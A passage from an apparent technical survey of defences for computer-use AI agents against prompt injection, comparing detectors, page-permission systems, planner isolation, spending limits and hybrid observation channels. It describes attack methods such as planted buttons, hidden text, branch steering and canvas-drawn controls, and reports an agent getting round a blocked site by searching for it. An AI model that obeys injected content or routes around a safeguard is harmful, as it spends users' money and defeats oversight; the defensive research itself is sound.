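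Small design details also have large effects. In a matched test on a copy of Gmail, Korgul and colleagues showed the same agents either a planted button or a planted link. Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked the button 46% of the time and the link 6% of the time, and the other two models showed similar gaps. On a copy of LinkedIn, attacks in a profile's "About" section succeeded in 52–59% of runs with three open models, compared with 1–4% for attacks in a random feed post. The agents' task was to assess the person, so the profile was a likely place for relevant text.

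The number of attempts changes the headline figure. Liao and colleagues also report how often an attack succeeded in at least two runs and in all three. If X is the number of successes in three runs, the average rate per run is

[P(X ≥ 1) + P(X ≥ 2) + P(X = 3)] / 3

For the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives (42.9 + 32.5 + 21.6) / 3, or 32.3% per run. For Operator, the 7.6% in the table corresponds to 2.9% per run. If runs were independent, a 32.3% success rate per run would give at least one success in three runs 69% of the time. The actual rate was 43%, because some scenarios worked repeatedly and others almost never did. Repeating a failed message therefore helps an attacker less than independence would imply, and writing a new one may help more.

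Safeguards around the model made the largest difference in the study. Operator had one module that checked for injections and another that prompted the user to approve critical actions. With both in place, attacks succeeded in 7.6% of tests, but the rate rose to 30.9% when the researchers simulated a user who approved everything. Much of the protection therefore depended on the user paying attention, and even an attentive user could not have seen an instruction hidden in faint text or a label.

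More capable models are not automatically safer. Liao and colleagues chose 50 of the most successful attacks and had newer agents perform the whole task, including finding the page with the injection. The attacks succeeded at high rates, partly because the researchers had selected them for their earlier success.

| Agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Operator | 10% |
| Operator without its checks | 42% |
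| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |

In 15 of its 50 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never reached the injection. Opus 4.5 usually reached it and could carry out the attacker's instructions. Opus 4.6 reached it every time, recognized it as an attack in 25 runs and carried it out in the other 25. Its improvement over Opus 4.5 therefore came from recognizing attacks, while weaker agents had low rates partly because they were less capable. Opus 4.6 is several releases behind Opus 5.5, so the table doesn't give a rate for agents on sale in late 2026.

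### Detectors that use only the screenshot

A deployer whose agent has no structured state can still check its screenshots for injections. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines two tests, runs before each action and needs only the screenshot.

The first measures how much the image varies from place to place. At each pixel, the program calculates the gradient ∇x, which is large where brightness changes sharply. It then takes the variance of the gradient's size over the whole image:

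φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

E stands for the average over all pixels. An ordinary page with photos, text and controls has a high φ. According to Du and colleagues, injected content tends to smooth out this variation, so the detector treats an unusually low φ as suspicious. They set the threshold so that this test alone would flag at most 5% of harmless images.

The second test looks for suspicious wording. The program runs text recognition on the original screenshot and on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted, which can reveal hidden text. It then searches the combined text for patterns such as requests for credentials, invitations to click a link and commands to override the user's task.

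The evaluation used 2,185 malicious images from eight published attacks and 948 harmless ones. The comparison below is with GPT-4o prompted to detect injections.

| Measure | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, average over the eight types | 66% | 55% |
| Detected, fake pop-up windows | 70% | 84% |
| Detected, malicious posts by users | 71% | 92% |
| Detected, slight pixel changes across a page | 53% | 0% |
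| Detected, altered product images in screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| False alarms, pictures with embedded text | 4% | 0% |
| False alarms, screenshots | 14% | 0% |
| Time per image | 1.81 s | 14.50 s |

GPT-4o did better on attacks that use readable text and missed the ones that work through pixels. SnapGuard caught some of both, but it also raised false alarms. The two could complement each other, although running both would take too long for a check before every click. SnapGuard alone takes 1.81 seconds, which lengthens the observation-to-action gap unless the harness runs the detector while the model generates its response.

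For an agent that works from screenshots, the 14% false-alarm rate is the relevant one. If alarms on successive screenshots were independent, a harmless task with 20 screenshots would trigger at least one alarm with a probability of

1 − 0.86²⁰ ≈ 95%

Alarms on similar screens probably occur together, which would lower this figure, but a user would still see many alarms, most of them false. If one screenshot in 1,000 contained an attack and the detector caught 66% of attacks, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. A user who learns this from experience is likely to start approving everything.

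The detection rates also come from attacks that existed before the detector. An attacker who knows how it works could add texture to the image or reword the instruction to avoid the listed patterns. When the detector flags a screenshot, a deployer can reasonably slow the agent down or withhold risky actions, such as payments, for the rest of the task. Passing the detector is weak evidence that a screenshot is safe, since the detector missed about a third of the known attacks.

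## Constraints that need structured state

Suppose a user tells an agent never to place an order above $100 without asking first. To enforce this rule, a program outside the model has to check each action before the harness carries it out. If the agent works only from screenshots, that program receives something like this:

```
click(140, 247)
```

A click's coordinates give its position on the screen, but not whether it places an order, opens a menu or does nothing. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) discuss a nearly identical rule, a $50 limit on Amazon orders. They point out that a rule about coordinates makes no sense, because the same point can mean different things depending on the website, its current state and the screen resolution.

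With structured state, the program could receive this record of the same click:

```
element:      button "Place order"
form value:   total = 148.00 USD
destination:  POST /orders, to the shop's own server
```

POST is the type of message a browser normally uses to submit a form. The program can now compare 148 with 100, hold back the click and ask the user.

| What the program needs | Click at (140, 247) | Structured record | Remaining difficulty |
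|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the click places an order | Missing | Button name and destination | A button called "Continue" may also place one |
| Who receives the order | Missing | Destination | The shop may pass it on to another seller |
| The amount | Missing | Form value | It may leave out delivery or use another currency |
| Whether the user approved that amount | Missing | Missing | The harness has to keep its own record of approvals |

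### Where a rule on elements can still fail

The simplest version of the rule stops any click on "Place order" when the total is above $100. It fails if the shop renames the button "Buy now", or if the agent submits the form by pressing Enter. Three $60 orders would also pass, although together they cost $180, so a rule about total spending needs a running sum.

A reference such as `e12` is hardly more informative than coordinates. Villa and Tan (2026) note in *Prismata* that clicking a numbered element might complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement, depending on the page. The program also needs the element's name and surroundings.

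An agent that is blocked from taking one action can sometimes reach the same result with another. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent's command for opening the discussion site Hacker News, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Their own system, a Chrome extension, therefore checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server. Whether an agent places an order on a shopping site with a click, the Enter key or a script in the page, the browser has to send such a request.

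The extension needs a list of what each request does and which field holds the total. Meng and colleagues call this list an agent sitemap and expect websites to publish it. A language model selects the rules for each task from those the site's developers offer. It selects the right rules more than 94% of the time, so some tasks still get the wrong ones. The checks make tasks take 7% to 15% longer.

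The model that operates the software doesn't need any of this structure in its input. A harness can take the coordinates from a screenshot-only agent, look up the element at that point and apply the rule to it. *Visual Confused Deputy*, a 2026 paper, argues for such an independent check. It describes agents that misread the screen and so approve and carry out a privileged action nobody intended. Liu and colleagues note that on desktops the harness can sometimes press a button through the accessibility interface instead of using coordinates.

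### Prismata: permissions that follow the page tree

Prismata, a system from UC Berkeley, applies permissions to whole web pages without needing a list from each site. It sits between the browser and the agent and controls which parts of a page the agent may see and use for its current task. It relies on the DOM, in which every element except the root is inside another. A button's path is the chain of elements from the root to that button.

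A language model first assesses each button, link and form field using only the user's task and the element's path. The path to "Place order" might include the main area of the page and the order form. A hostile review elsewhere on the page isn't part of that path, so it can't influence this first assessment.

A second procedure labels each part of the page by origin: the site's developer, a user, a seller on the site, or an outside party such as an advertiser. It works down from the root and hides everything below the current element, so the model can tell from a heading such as "Customer reviews" where the reviews come from before it reads any of them. Everything inside a labelled part inherits its label, and no element can be more trusted than its parent. A review written to look like an official notice from the shop is still labelled as a review. The idea comes from the Biba model, a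 1977 scheme for protecting trusted data from less trusted sources.

Each element e gets the stricter of the two results:

permission(e) = min(permission from the task, permission from the origin)

Prismata then removes untrusted content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. If the user wants the best-reviewed printer paper, the reviews stay visible, but the links and buttons inside them lose their references, so the agent can't click them. Ordinary code applies the permissions and checks every action again before it reaches the browser.

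The method is weakest when untrusted text lies on the path to a control and nothing before it reveals its origin. Villa and Tan found 90,408 places with untrusted content in a collection of 5,664 pages, and 94 of them (about 0.1%) had this problem. Only 1,086 of the places contain anything to click or fill in, and the 94 make up 8.7% of those. Most of the 94 are ordinary links, and clicking them shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. Language models labelled the collection, so the counts include their mistakes.

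The main tests used WebArena with three kinds of pop-up, each meant to lure the agent to a malicious site. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini and read accessibility trees.

| Condition | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
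| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Pop-up offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Pop-up claims the task is complete | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Pop-up says to ignore earlier instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

Without an attack, the agent's task completion rate fell by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Model costs for a set of 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62.

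Prismata is well suited to pop-ups because few tasks need advertisements, so it can remove them. Tasks that involve reading reviews are harder because the text stays visible and can still influence which permitted action the agent chooses. A fake review that praises a bad product is outside the method's scope. Villa and Tan also used WASP, a separate set of injection tests for web agents, but only one of its 42 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

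The labels are fairly accurate. An expert labelled 20 pages by hand and would have kept 98.7% of the elements that the most precise model left available. At that rate, a page with 200 available elements would include two or three that the expert would have removed.

### When only pixels exist

Prismata works on text, and Villa and Tan leave screenshots to future work. A screenshot has no tree through which labels can be passed down. It also has no references to remove, and the agent can click any point.

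If the interface has a DOM, the harness can transfer the labels to the screenshot. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) covers untrusted regions with labelled placeholders in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. When the model picks a point, a program looks up the element there and checks that the agent may use it and that it suits the action, for example that a field accepts text. The researchers hand-wrote the rules that identify untrusted regions.

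A remote desktop or a custom-drawn program offers no such source. A deployer can mask a fixed rectangle, such as a message pane, but the mask fails when the pane moves. A vision model could guess which regions are untrusted, but it would have to read the attacker's content, and the attacker could imitate the program's own controls. A model also guesses Prismata's labels, but the tree limits how much the attacker can influence them and how far a mistake can spread.

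### A plan written before the agent looks

Planner isolation doesn't depend on labelling the screen. It prevents the model that makes the decisions from seeing the screen at all. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to computer use in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. A trusted planner, which is a language model, receives only the user's request and a list of functions. Before any model reads the screen, the planner writes a complete program for the task, with branches for situations that might arise. Part of an invented plan for a purchase could look like this:

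```
total = read_number("order total")
if total <= 100:
    click(find("Place order button"))
else:
    ask_user(total)
```

An ordinary interpreter runs the program. The functions `read_number` and `find` call a second, quarantined model, which looks at the screen and returns a number or a position. This model can't add steps to the plan. If a review contains an instruction to change the account's password and the plan has no such step, the agent can't follow it. The guarantee that only planned steps run is called control-flow integrity.

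The planner has to anticipate cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks without seeing any of them. Plans averaged 213 lines, with about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. The design doesn't fit tasks whose steps come from untrusted content, such as following the instructions in an email.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of frontier performance on OSWorld, but this figure allows five attempts per task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the system completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts and 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt. The task counts imply that these 109 are the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent with a limit of 15 steps. Counting the best of five attempts makes sense only if someone can recognize the successful one and the others do no harm. This is reasonable to assume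 for looking up a fact, but a system that attempts a purchase five times could place five orders.

Content on the screen can still influence which approved branch the interpreter takes. In the invented plan, the decision depends entirely on `total`. If misleading content makes the second model return 48 instead of 148, the agent places the order without asking, even though every step it takes is in the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the second model's answers against the DOM and against another model, but neither check was reliable.

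A fixed plan doesn't stop misleading page content from changing where the agent clicks, either. Choudhary and colleagues tested the single-plan design on WebArena's forum with such content on the page. In four of five runs, the agent followed the right branch of the plan but clicked the wrong control.

Their own system masks untrusted content before it searches for a control. Instead of the long plan, a model writes a short program for each step, based on the masked screen. The program fixes in advance which queries it will run on the hidden content and how it may use the results. If the task is to copy a review into a product description, the review can supply the text but can't change which field receives it.

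On 400 WebArena tasks with three 2026 models, this agent completed 53.6%, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for the single-plan design. Individual results ranged from a loss of 13.4 points in one set-up with Claude Opus 5 to a gain of 20.4 points in one with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tasks took about three times as long as without protection. These tests covered only normal use. The security claim depends on a proof, which assumes that the hand-written rules mark everything an attacker controls as untrusted.

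### Limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single plan and adds limits to its branches. Before any model reads the screen, the planner in the paper's system, COBRA, lists the servers each branch may contact, the tools it may call and the values it may send. Every web request and MCP tool call then passes through a proxy, a program that checks it against the current branch's limits. Each branch's permissions expire when the branch ends.

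In the purchase plan, the first branch could allow an order request only to the shop's server and only if the total is at most $100. If the second model misreads $148 as $48, the interpreter still enters that branch. But the shop's page sends a request containing 148, and the proxy blocks it because it checks the amount in the request, not the amount the model read from the screen.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks and 199 attack cases, and COBRA blocked every attack. When they switched off the component that each test targeted, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded. On the cases that other designs could also run, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain branching plan and 94.4% against an ordinary agent. The tests closely follow COBRA's own components, so the results are good evidence that those components work but weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

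On harmless versions of these tasks, COBRA retained 97% of the success of the plain branching plan, which was already reduced by planning without observing the software. The table compares COBRA with ordinary agents on OSWorld-MCP, a set of 361 tasks where agents can also use MCP tools. Each system had up to five attempts per task.

| Model that works with the screen | Planner in COBRA | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
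|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model | GPT-5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The small model did better because GPT-5 did its planning. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed about a quarter fewer tasks than the ordinary agent.

How precisely COBRA can limit an agent depends on what the website provides. Without an agent sitemap, it can control only which servers the agent contacts. In tests based on WASP, COBRA without sitemaps blocked all five attacks that involved another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post, which COBRA can't detect by checking requests.

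Websites rarely publish such sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts them by exploring a site. Its unedited drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one test and 18 of 26 in another. Someone still has to review the drafts and update them when the site changes.

Even a complete sitemap may not be enough to enforce the $100 rule. If the order request contains only item numbers and the shop's server calculates the price, the proxy has no total to check. COBRA would then have to read the price from the screen, where it might confuse the shop's text with an advertisement. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the limit in that case. The proxies also don't cover an email program that uses its own protocol, or a desktop program that writes directly to the disk.

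### Constraints that work with any channel

Some constraints apply outside the application, so they work the same way whether the agent uses screenshots, trees or scripts. Most are too coarse to pick out a single order.

OpenAI recommends running computer use in an isolated browser or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own disk and programs. For a browser on the developer's own computer, it advises turning off extensions and access to local files, and withholding the computer's environment variables, which may contain passwords. If the isolation works, the agent can't read or delete the user's files, but it can still misuse any account it has logged in to. For example, it could place an unwanted order, and resetting the virtual machine wouldn't cancel it.

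Restricted accounts can enforce a spending limit without any information from the page. If the agent's only means of payment is a prepaid card with $100 on it, the card issuer declines a larger purchase whatever the model saw or clicked. Several small orders can't get around the limit, because each one reduces the balance. But the user has no chance to approve a larger purchase, so the issuer also declines ones the user would have allowed. The card also doesn't stop the agent from spending $90 on the wrong item, or from charging another card if the shop has one on file. A company can get closer to the original rule by giving the agent an account that can only draft orders, which a colleague must then submit.

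A network allowlist blocks connections to every server that isn't on it, which stops the agent from opening an attacker's website or sending data there directly. The list also has to include the servers that supply a site's images, scripts and payment forms, and data might leave through any of them. The allowlist can't distinguish a purchase from a search within a permitted site, and an attacker with an account there could receive private data as an ordinary message.

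Limits on which sites an agent may use are equivalent only if the harness applies them to every page load. If a limit covers only the agent's command for opening an address, the agent can still load pages through links and search results, as the Hacker News test showed.

Human confirmation is the only one of these measures that includes the "asking" in the user's rule. OpenAI's guide sorts actions by how much involvement they need from the user:

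- The user takes over for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a browser's security warnings.
- The agent asks immediately before it deletes data, installs downloaded software, sends a message or confirms a payment.
- Permission in the original request is enough for logging in to a site the user named or uploading a file.

Typing sensitive data into a form already counts as sharing it, so the agent needs permission before it types.

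If the harness enforces confirmation, no order goes through until a person approves it. But the harness has to recognize which actions place orders, which again takes structured state. If it has only click coordinates, it can either require confirmation before every click or rely on the model to trigger it. A long task can take hundreds of actions, far more than a person would check carefully, and a model that has followed an injected instruction may not trigger confirmation.

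If the model writes the approval question, it can present a $148 order as a $48 one. The harness should take the item, total and delivery address from the form or the request, and treat the approval as valid only for that combination, so that the user is asked again if the price changes. If the application exposes none of these values, the user can take over for the last step and read the checkout page directly. This catches the model's misreading of a genuine page, but a convincing fake could still deceive the user.

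## Agents that combine channels

A screenshot and an accessibility tree miss different things, so an agent with both can observe more than an agent with only one. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a set of safety tests for web agents, includes tasks where only one of the two contains the answer. In one task, the agent has to count the colour groups among twelve contacts shown on coloured backgrounds, but the tree lists the contacts without their colours. In other tasks, the answer is in the tree but not in the screenshot.

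Hybrid Computer Use, a Microsoft Research system by Wang and colleagues, adds two channels to the one a general-purpose agent already has through its code, shell and file tools. One reads accessibility trees and acts on their elements, and the other takes screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard input. The model can observe through one channel and act through another. The system has no planner of its own, so it works inside existing harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code.

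### One step with the accessibility tool

The accessibility tool first gives the model a shortened view of a window's tree. It removes empty containers, merges neighbouring pieces of text and summarizes long runs of similar entries. The tool assigns each element a reference before shortening the tree and keeps the full record, so the model can search for elements that the view leaves out. For one window of the note-taking program Obsidian, the view took 1,237 tokens, compared with 30,526 in OSWorld 2.0's standard format. Most of that reduction comes from a more compact format, since the shortening alone cut the view by only about 13%.

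The model then sends a batch of up to 64 steps, each either an action or a wait. A wait pauses the batch until a stated condition is true, such as a dialog being open or a checkbox being ticked. To export a file, the model can click "Export", wait for the dialog, type a file name, press Enter and wait for the dialog to close, all in one call. If an action fails or a wait times out, the batch stops and the tool reports how many steps it completed. Waits make batches less risky because later actions don't depend entirely on the model's guess about what earlier ones would do.

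Finally, the tool reports what changed. On an invented checkout page, a simplified report might look like this:

```
effect:   r21 checkbox "Gift wrap" checked=false→true
windows:  no change
changed:  r30 text "Total" $48.00→$52.00
```

The model can often continue from this report without looking at the page again. A harness could read the same report and, in this case, detect that the total had passed a $50 limit.

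### What the guards check

All three channels act on the same desktop, so an action through one can invalidate what the agent learned through another. A mouse click might close a dialog while the model still holds references to its buttons. Two guards, one for elements and one for coordinates, check each action in a batch in turn:

1. If the action names an element, the tool finds that element again in the running application. It must be the same element as before, and it must be able to carry out the action.
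2. If the action gives coordinates, the tool compares the current window layout with the layout at the time of the last screenshot. The comparison covers the size of the desktop, the visible windows and their stacking order, the active window, and the windows at the target point.
3. If the check passes, the tool sends the input.
4. If the check fails, the tool sends nothing for that action or any later one in the batch. It returns fresh information or asks the model to look again.

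The coordinate check covers windows but not their contents. If a banner pushes "Place order" down within the browser, the window layout stays the same and the click lands on whatever has taken the button's place. Xu's pixel comparison could detect that change, but some harmless animations would also trigger it. The element check still finds a button that has moved, but neither it nor the coordinate check detects a higher price.

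In the tests with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 desktop calls (0.8%) produced errors about outdated targets or screens. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of these calls would have hit the wrong control.

The guards apply only to input that goes through the two desktop tools. The agent also has a shell, which can run programs that click and type. The system's instructions prohibit the model from using such programs, but a deployer who relies on the guards would have to remove those programs or restrict the shell. Shell edits can also conflict with an open application. If the agent edits a document's file while it is open in a word processor, the next save in the word processor overwrites the edit. The instructions include a warning about this, but the guards don't prevent it.

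### CUA Driver, Tactile and UFO2

CUA Driver, an open-source tool that Wang and colleagues use as their baseline, also supports all three channels. By default it returns the tree and a screenshot together. It tries to act in the background without disturbing the user's active window, whereas Hybrid Computer Use takes over the active window when an action needs it. CUA Driver requires the model to refresh its list of elements before acting and to confirm the result through a separate operation.

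Tactile, by Liu and colleagues, has a fixed order of preference: accessibility data, then text recognition, then visual control. It labels each candidate element with its source and merges sources that support the same target, for instance when the recognized word "Send" lies over an accessible button. UFO2 combines Windows accessibility data with visual detection of controls, and it can act through the screen or through an application's API.

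Adding Tactile to Codex raised its success on a set of Mac tasks from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was larger where the applications exposed useful accessibility data (from 45.2% to 55.3%) than where they didn't (from 27.8% to 33.3%). Liu and colleagues also report gains for four agents on 96 tasks, but those figures are an upper bound. They took the best result for each task from three settings, one of which was the agent without Tactile, so adding Tactile could not lower the score.

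### Results on OSWorld 2.0

Wang and colleagues ran Hybrid Computer Use on all 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

| System | Model | Partial credit | Full completion | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaderboard result | Claude Opus 5 | 68.31% | 31.43% | $28.43 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | Claude Opus 5 | 72.06% | 35.19% | $22.67 |
| CUA Driver | GPT-6 Astra | 68.82% | 31.50% | $10.05 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | GPT-6 Astra | 72.37% | 32.40% | $10.03 |

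The two results with GPT-6 Astra come from the same harness with the same code tools, so the comparison isolates the design of the desktop tools. Hybrid Computer Use earned 3.55 points more partial credit than CUA Driver and averaged 38 minutes per task instead of 48. It fully completed 35 tasks, compared with 34 for CUA Driver. Both have all three channels, so the comparison doesn't measure the advantage of a hybrid agent over a screenshot-only one.

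The comparison for Claude Opus 5 is less direct because the leaderboard run used a different harness. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 72.6% partial credit with its own computer-use loop, slightly higher than the score for Hybrid Computer Use. OpenAI ran only a subset of the tasks, so the two scores don't show which approach is better.

### What each channel contributes

A second experiment removed one component at a time. It used GPT-5.4 on 361 tasks from the original OSWorld, with three runs of each set-up.

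| Set-up | Score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| All three channels | 65.6% | 28.6 |
| Without the screenshot and mouse tool | 66.1% | 32.2 |
| Without the accessibility tool | 62.8% | 33.3 |
| Without the written guide to the tools | 64.0% | 33.5 |
| CUA Driver | 62.3% | 40.7 |

Removing the accessibility tool lowered the score in every run. Removing the screenshot and mouse tool lowered the score slightly in two runs and raised it in the third, so the only clear effect of removing it was about 12% more steps. The agent kept its code tools throughout, so none of the results are for a screenshot-only agent. The written guide mainly prevented badly formed calls, which fell from 17.4% to 1.4% of desktop calls.

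For similar software, a deployer might therefore withhold the screenshot and mouse tool with little drop in task success. That would rule out clicks at unchecked coordinates and attacks through altered pictures. The result comes from one model tested on Linux applications, mostly office programs and a browser. It wouldn't carry over to a program that draws its own controls.

Models with the same tools used them very differently.

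| Model | Gain over CUA Driver, in points | Desktop calls through the accessibility tool | Changed channel after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 80% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.8 | 68% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.9 | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.9 | 6% | 2% |

Most of Gemini's large gain came from tasks where it had run out of its 100 steps with CUA Driver. GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini often divided the work between the channels. In about 30% of the tasks where they used the screenshot and mouse tool, they used it only to view the screen and acted through the tree.

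These preferences affect safety because a safeguard that inspects element references would cover most of GPT-5.4's desktop calls and very few of Claude's. A company that switched from GPT-5.4 to Claude could lose most of that protection without changing its tools. Claude Opus 5.5 ran at low reasoning effort in this test, so its preference might change with the settings.

### Comparisons on matched tasks

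The ablation in *ProjGuard* is narrower because it varies only what the agent observes. Adding a tree to screenshots left GPT-5.2's completion rate unchanged and raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5 points. With numbered marks, both models completed 56.4% of the tasks, less than with screenshots alone. In the main experiment, completion rates had a standard deviation of three to four points across groups of tasks, so the smaller differences in the ablation could be chance. The tasks contained prompt injections, but the ablation reports only completion, so it does not show whether the tree changed how often the agents acted unsafely.

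*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use only the screen with agents that use only commands. Both kinds attempted the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same starting states and scoring programs. The command-line agents had to use ready-made commands for each application, called "skills", and their prompts forbade them to edit files directly.

The best screen-only agent, running GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command-line agent, running GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The gap is wider when the model stays the same. GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% through commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% through the screen but 24.3% through commands.

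Much of this gap came from missing commands. The researchers attributed 93.8% of 80 failures by the best command-line agent to skills that lacked a function or didn't work as documented. They then had GPT-5.5 compare the skills' code with every condition the scoring programs checked. The original skills could reliably satisfy 37.6% of the conditions. After repairs to the skills for the remaining conditions, the same agent passed 69.3% of the tasks.

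The repairs used the scoring programs' requirements, so 69.3% is an upper bound that may not carry over to new tasks. Better skills didn't help with every kind of task. Success on spreadsheet tasks fell from 47.2% to 41.7%, and success on web tasks stayed at 35.3%.

Of 80 failures by the best screen-only agent, 61.3% came from carrying out a procedure wrongly and 38.7% from not finding the right control. Explicit instructions giving menu paths and the order of steps barely changed the pass rate on 176 tasks (59.7% to 60.2%), but cut the average time from 397 to 315 seconds.

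The comparison changes the observation channel, the action channel and the quality of the tools at once, so it can't show whether screenshots are better or worse than structured state for observing software. It does show how much a structured interface depends on the work put into building it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded agents that mix the two approaches.

### When the channels disagree

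An agent with two views of the same button could compare them and treat a mismatch as a warning. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this by altering one value in a page's DOM, leaving the screenshot unchanged, and asking the model for the control's label. In one case, the screenshot showed a control labelled "Reservations", while the DOM gave its label as "Budget Truck".

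To separate misreading from misplaced trust, they first showed each model the screenshot alone. Their main measure is

gap = (cases read correctly from the screenshot, then answered with the DOM's value) / (cases read correctly from the screenshot)

GPT-5.4 read 93% of the screenshots correctly when it had only the screenshot. When it also received an altered DOM, it gave the DOM's wrong value in 51% of those cases. That rate ranged from 30% to 75% for the other six models. People who received the same two sources followed the altered DOM only 3% of the time.

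Live websites produce such conflicts without tampering. A clock or price ticker can change between the DOM capture and the screenshot. In 42 unedited cases of this kind, four open models followed the outdated DOM value 38% to 88% of the time. But they followed a hidden label in at most 8% of cases when it only described the control in other words.

How an agent specifies its clicks also matters. General-purpose models that clicked by choosing from a list of elements picked the wrong element in at least 80% of conflicts. Two specialist models that gave coordinates followed the altered structure in at most 7%, although they failed to click the right element in 5% to 36% of conflicts. But when an element existed in the structure and not on the screen, two models that gave coordinates still clicked its position 84% and 100% of the time.

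Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared several defences on four open models. The first column counts clicks on the element that the altered structure named, and the second counts every failure to click the correct element.

| Defence | Followed the altered structure | Failed the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% |
| Prompt that gives the screenshot priority | 92–97% | 95–100% |
| Look at the chosen element in the picture and refuse on a mismatch | 22–38% | 96–100% |
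| Same check, then search the screen for the right element | 28–43% | 56–75% |

The defence in the third row uses the warning sign in its simplest form. It turned most of the wrong clicks into refusals, but about a quarter to a third still got through. The study counts refusals as failures, though a user would prefer a refusal to a wrong purchase. The fourth defence completed more steps but needed about two extra model calls per action, and more on crowded phone screens. The open models had at most 30 billion parameters, so newer commercial agents may do better.

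The check looks only at the element the agent is about to use, because an alarm for any mismatch on the screen would go off too often. In an annotated collection of Android screens that the study cites, 37.4% of screens had at least one entry in the structure with no valid match on the display.

Cross-checking works best when the two channels fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a model misreads an order total in a screenshot 5% of the time, and the tree holds a wrong total 2% of the time, independently. Both are wrong in

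0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

of cases. Exactly one is wrong in

0.05 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.8%

of cases, so a harness that stops on every mismatch would interrupt about one order in fifteen. The calculation fails if an attacker wrote the page, because the same false total can then appear in both channels.

Foerster and colleagues found this problem in both checks they tried. In the first, an independent model received the DOM and the position of the planned click, and looked for mismatches such as a click on a transparent overlay or inside an advertising frame. An attacker who controlled an advertising banner could rewrite its DOM to pass. In the second, another model compared the screenshot with the first model's answer. An attacker could optimize an image so that the first model's answer also looked plausible to the second.

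A comparison can also miss an attack when neither view contains the relevant fact. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to malicious addresses. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against screenshot-only agents and against agents that also received a list of elements. The list gave each button's role and label but not its destination.

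### More ways in and more ways around

Each added channel also gives hostile content another way to reach the agent. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks on web agents, notes that hybrid methods offer flexibility but broaden the attack surface. In a system like Hybrid Computer Use, with three ways of observing and three ways of acting, anything the agent reads can influence anything it does, which makes nine combinations to consider. For example, an instruction in a hidden label could lead to a shell command, even if the deployer has put careful checks on every click.

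Wang and colleagues report no tests under attack. They designed the guards for accidental changes, and an injected instruction can pass them easily by naming a real, current button. Other researchers have attacked agents that combine screenshots with structured state, but those results don't show how an agent with a shell and these guards would behave.

A page's author can also influence which channel a hybrid agent uses. Hybrid Computer Use instructs the model to switch to screenshots and coordinates after one search of the tree fails to find a visible control. A hostile site could therefore draw its "Place order" button on a canvas so that the agent clicks it by coordinates, which leaves no element for an element-based check to inspect.

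The instructions add that "One failed channel is not a blocker while another channel can do the work." This is sensible when an application exposes a poor tree. But if a safeguard blocks a click on an order above $50, the model may treat the block as another failed channel and try the mouse or a script. A deployer who wants the limit to hold has to enforce it on all three channels, or at a point they all depend on, such as the payment account.

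## What tests can show about a deployed agent

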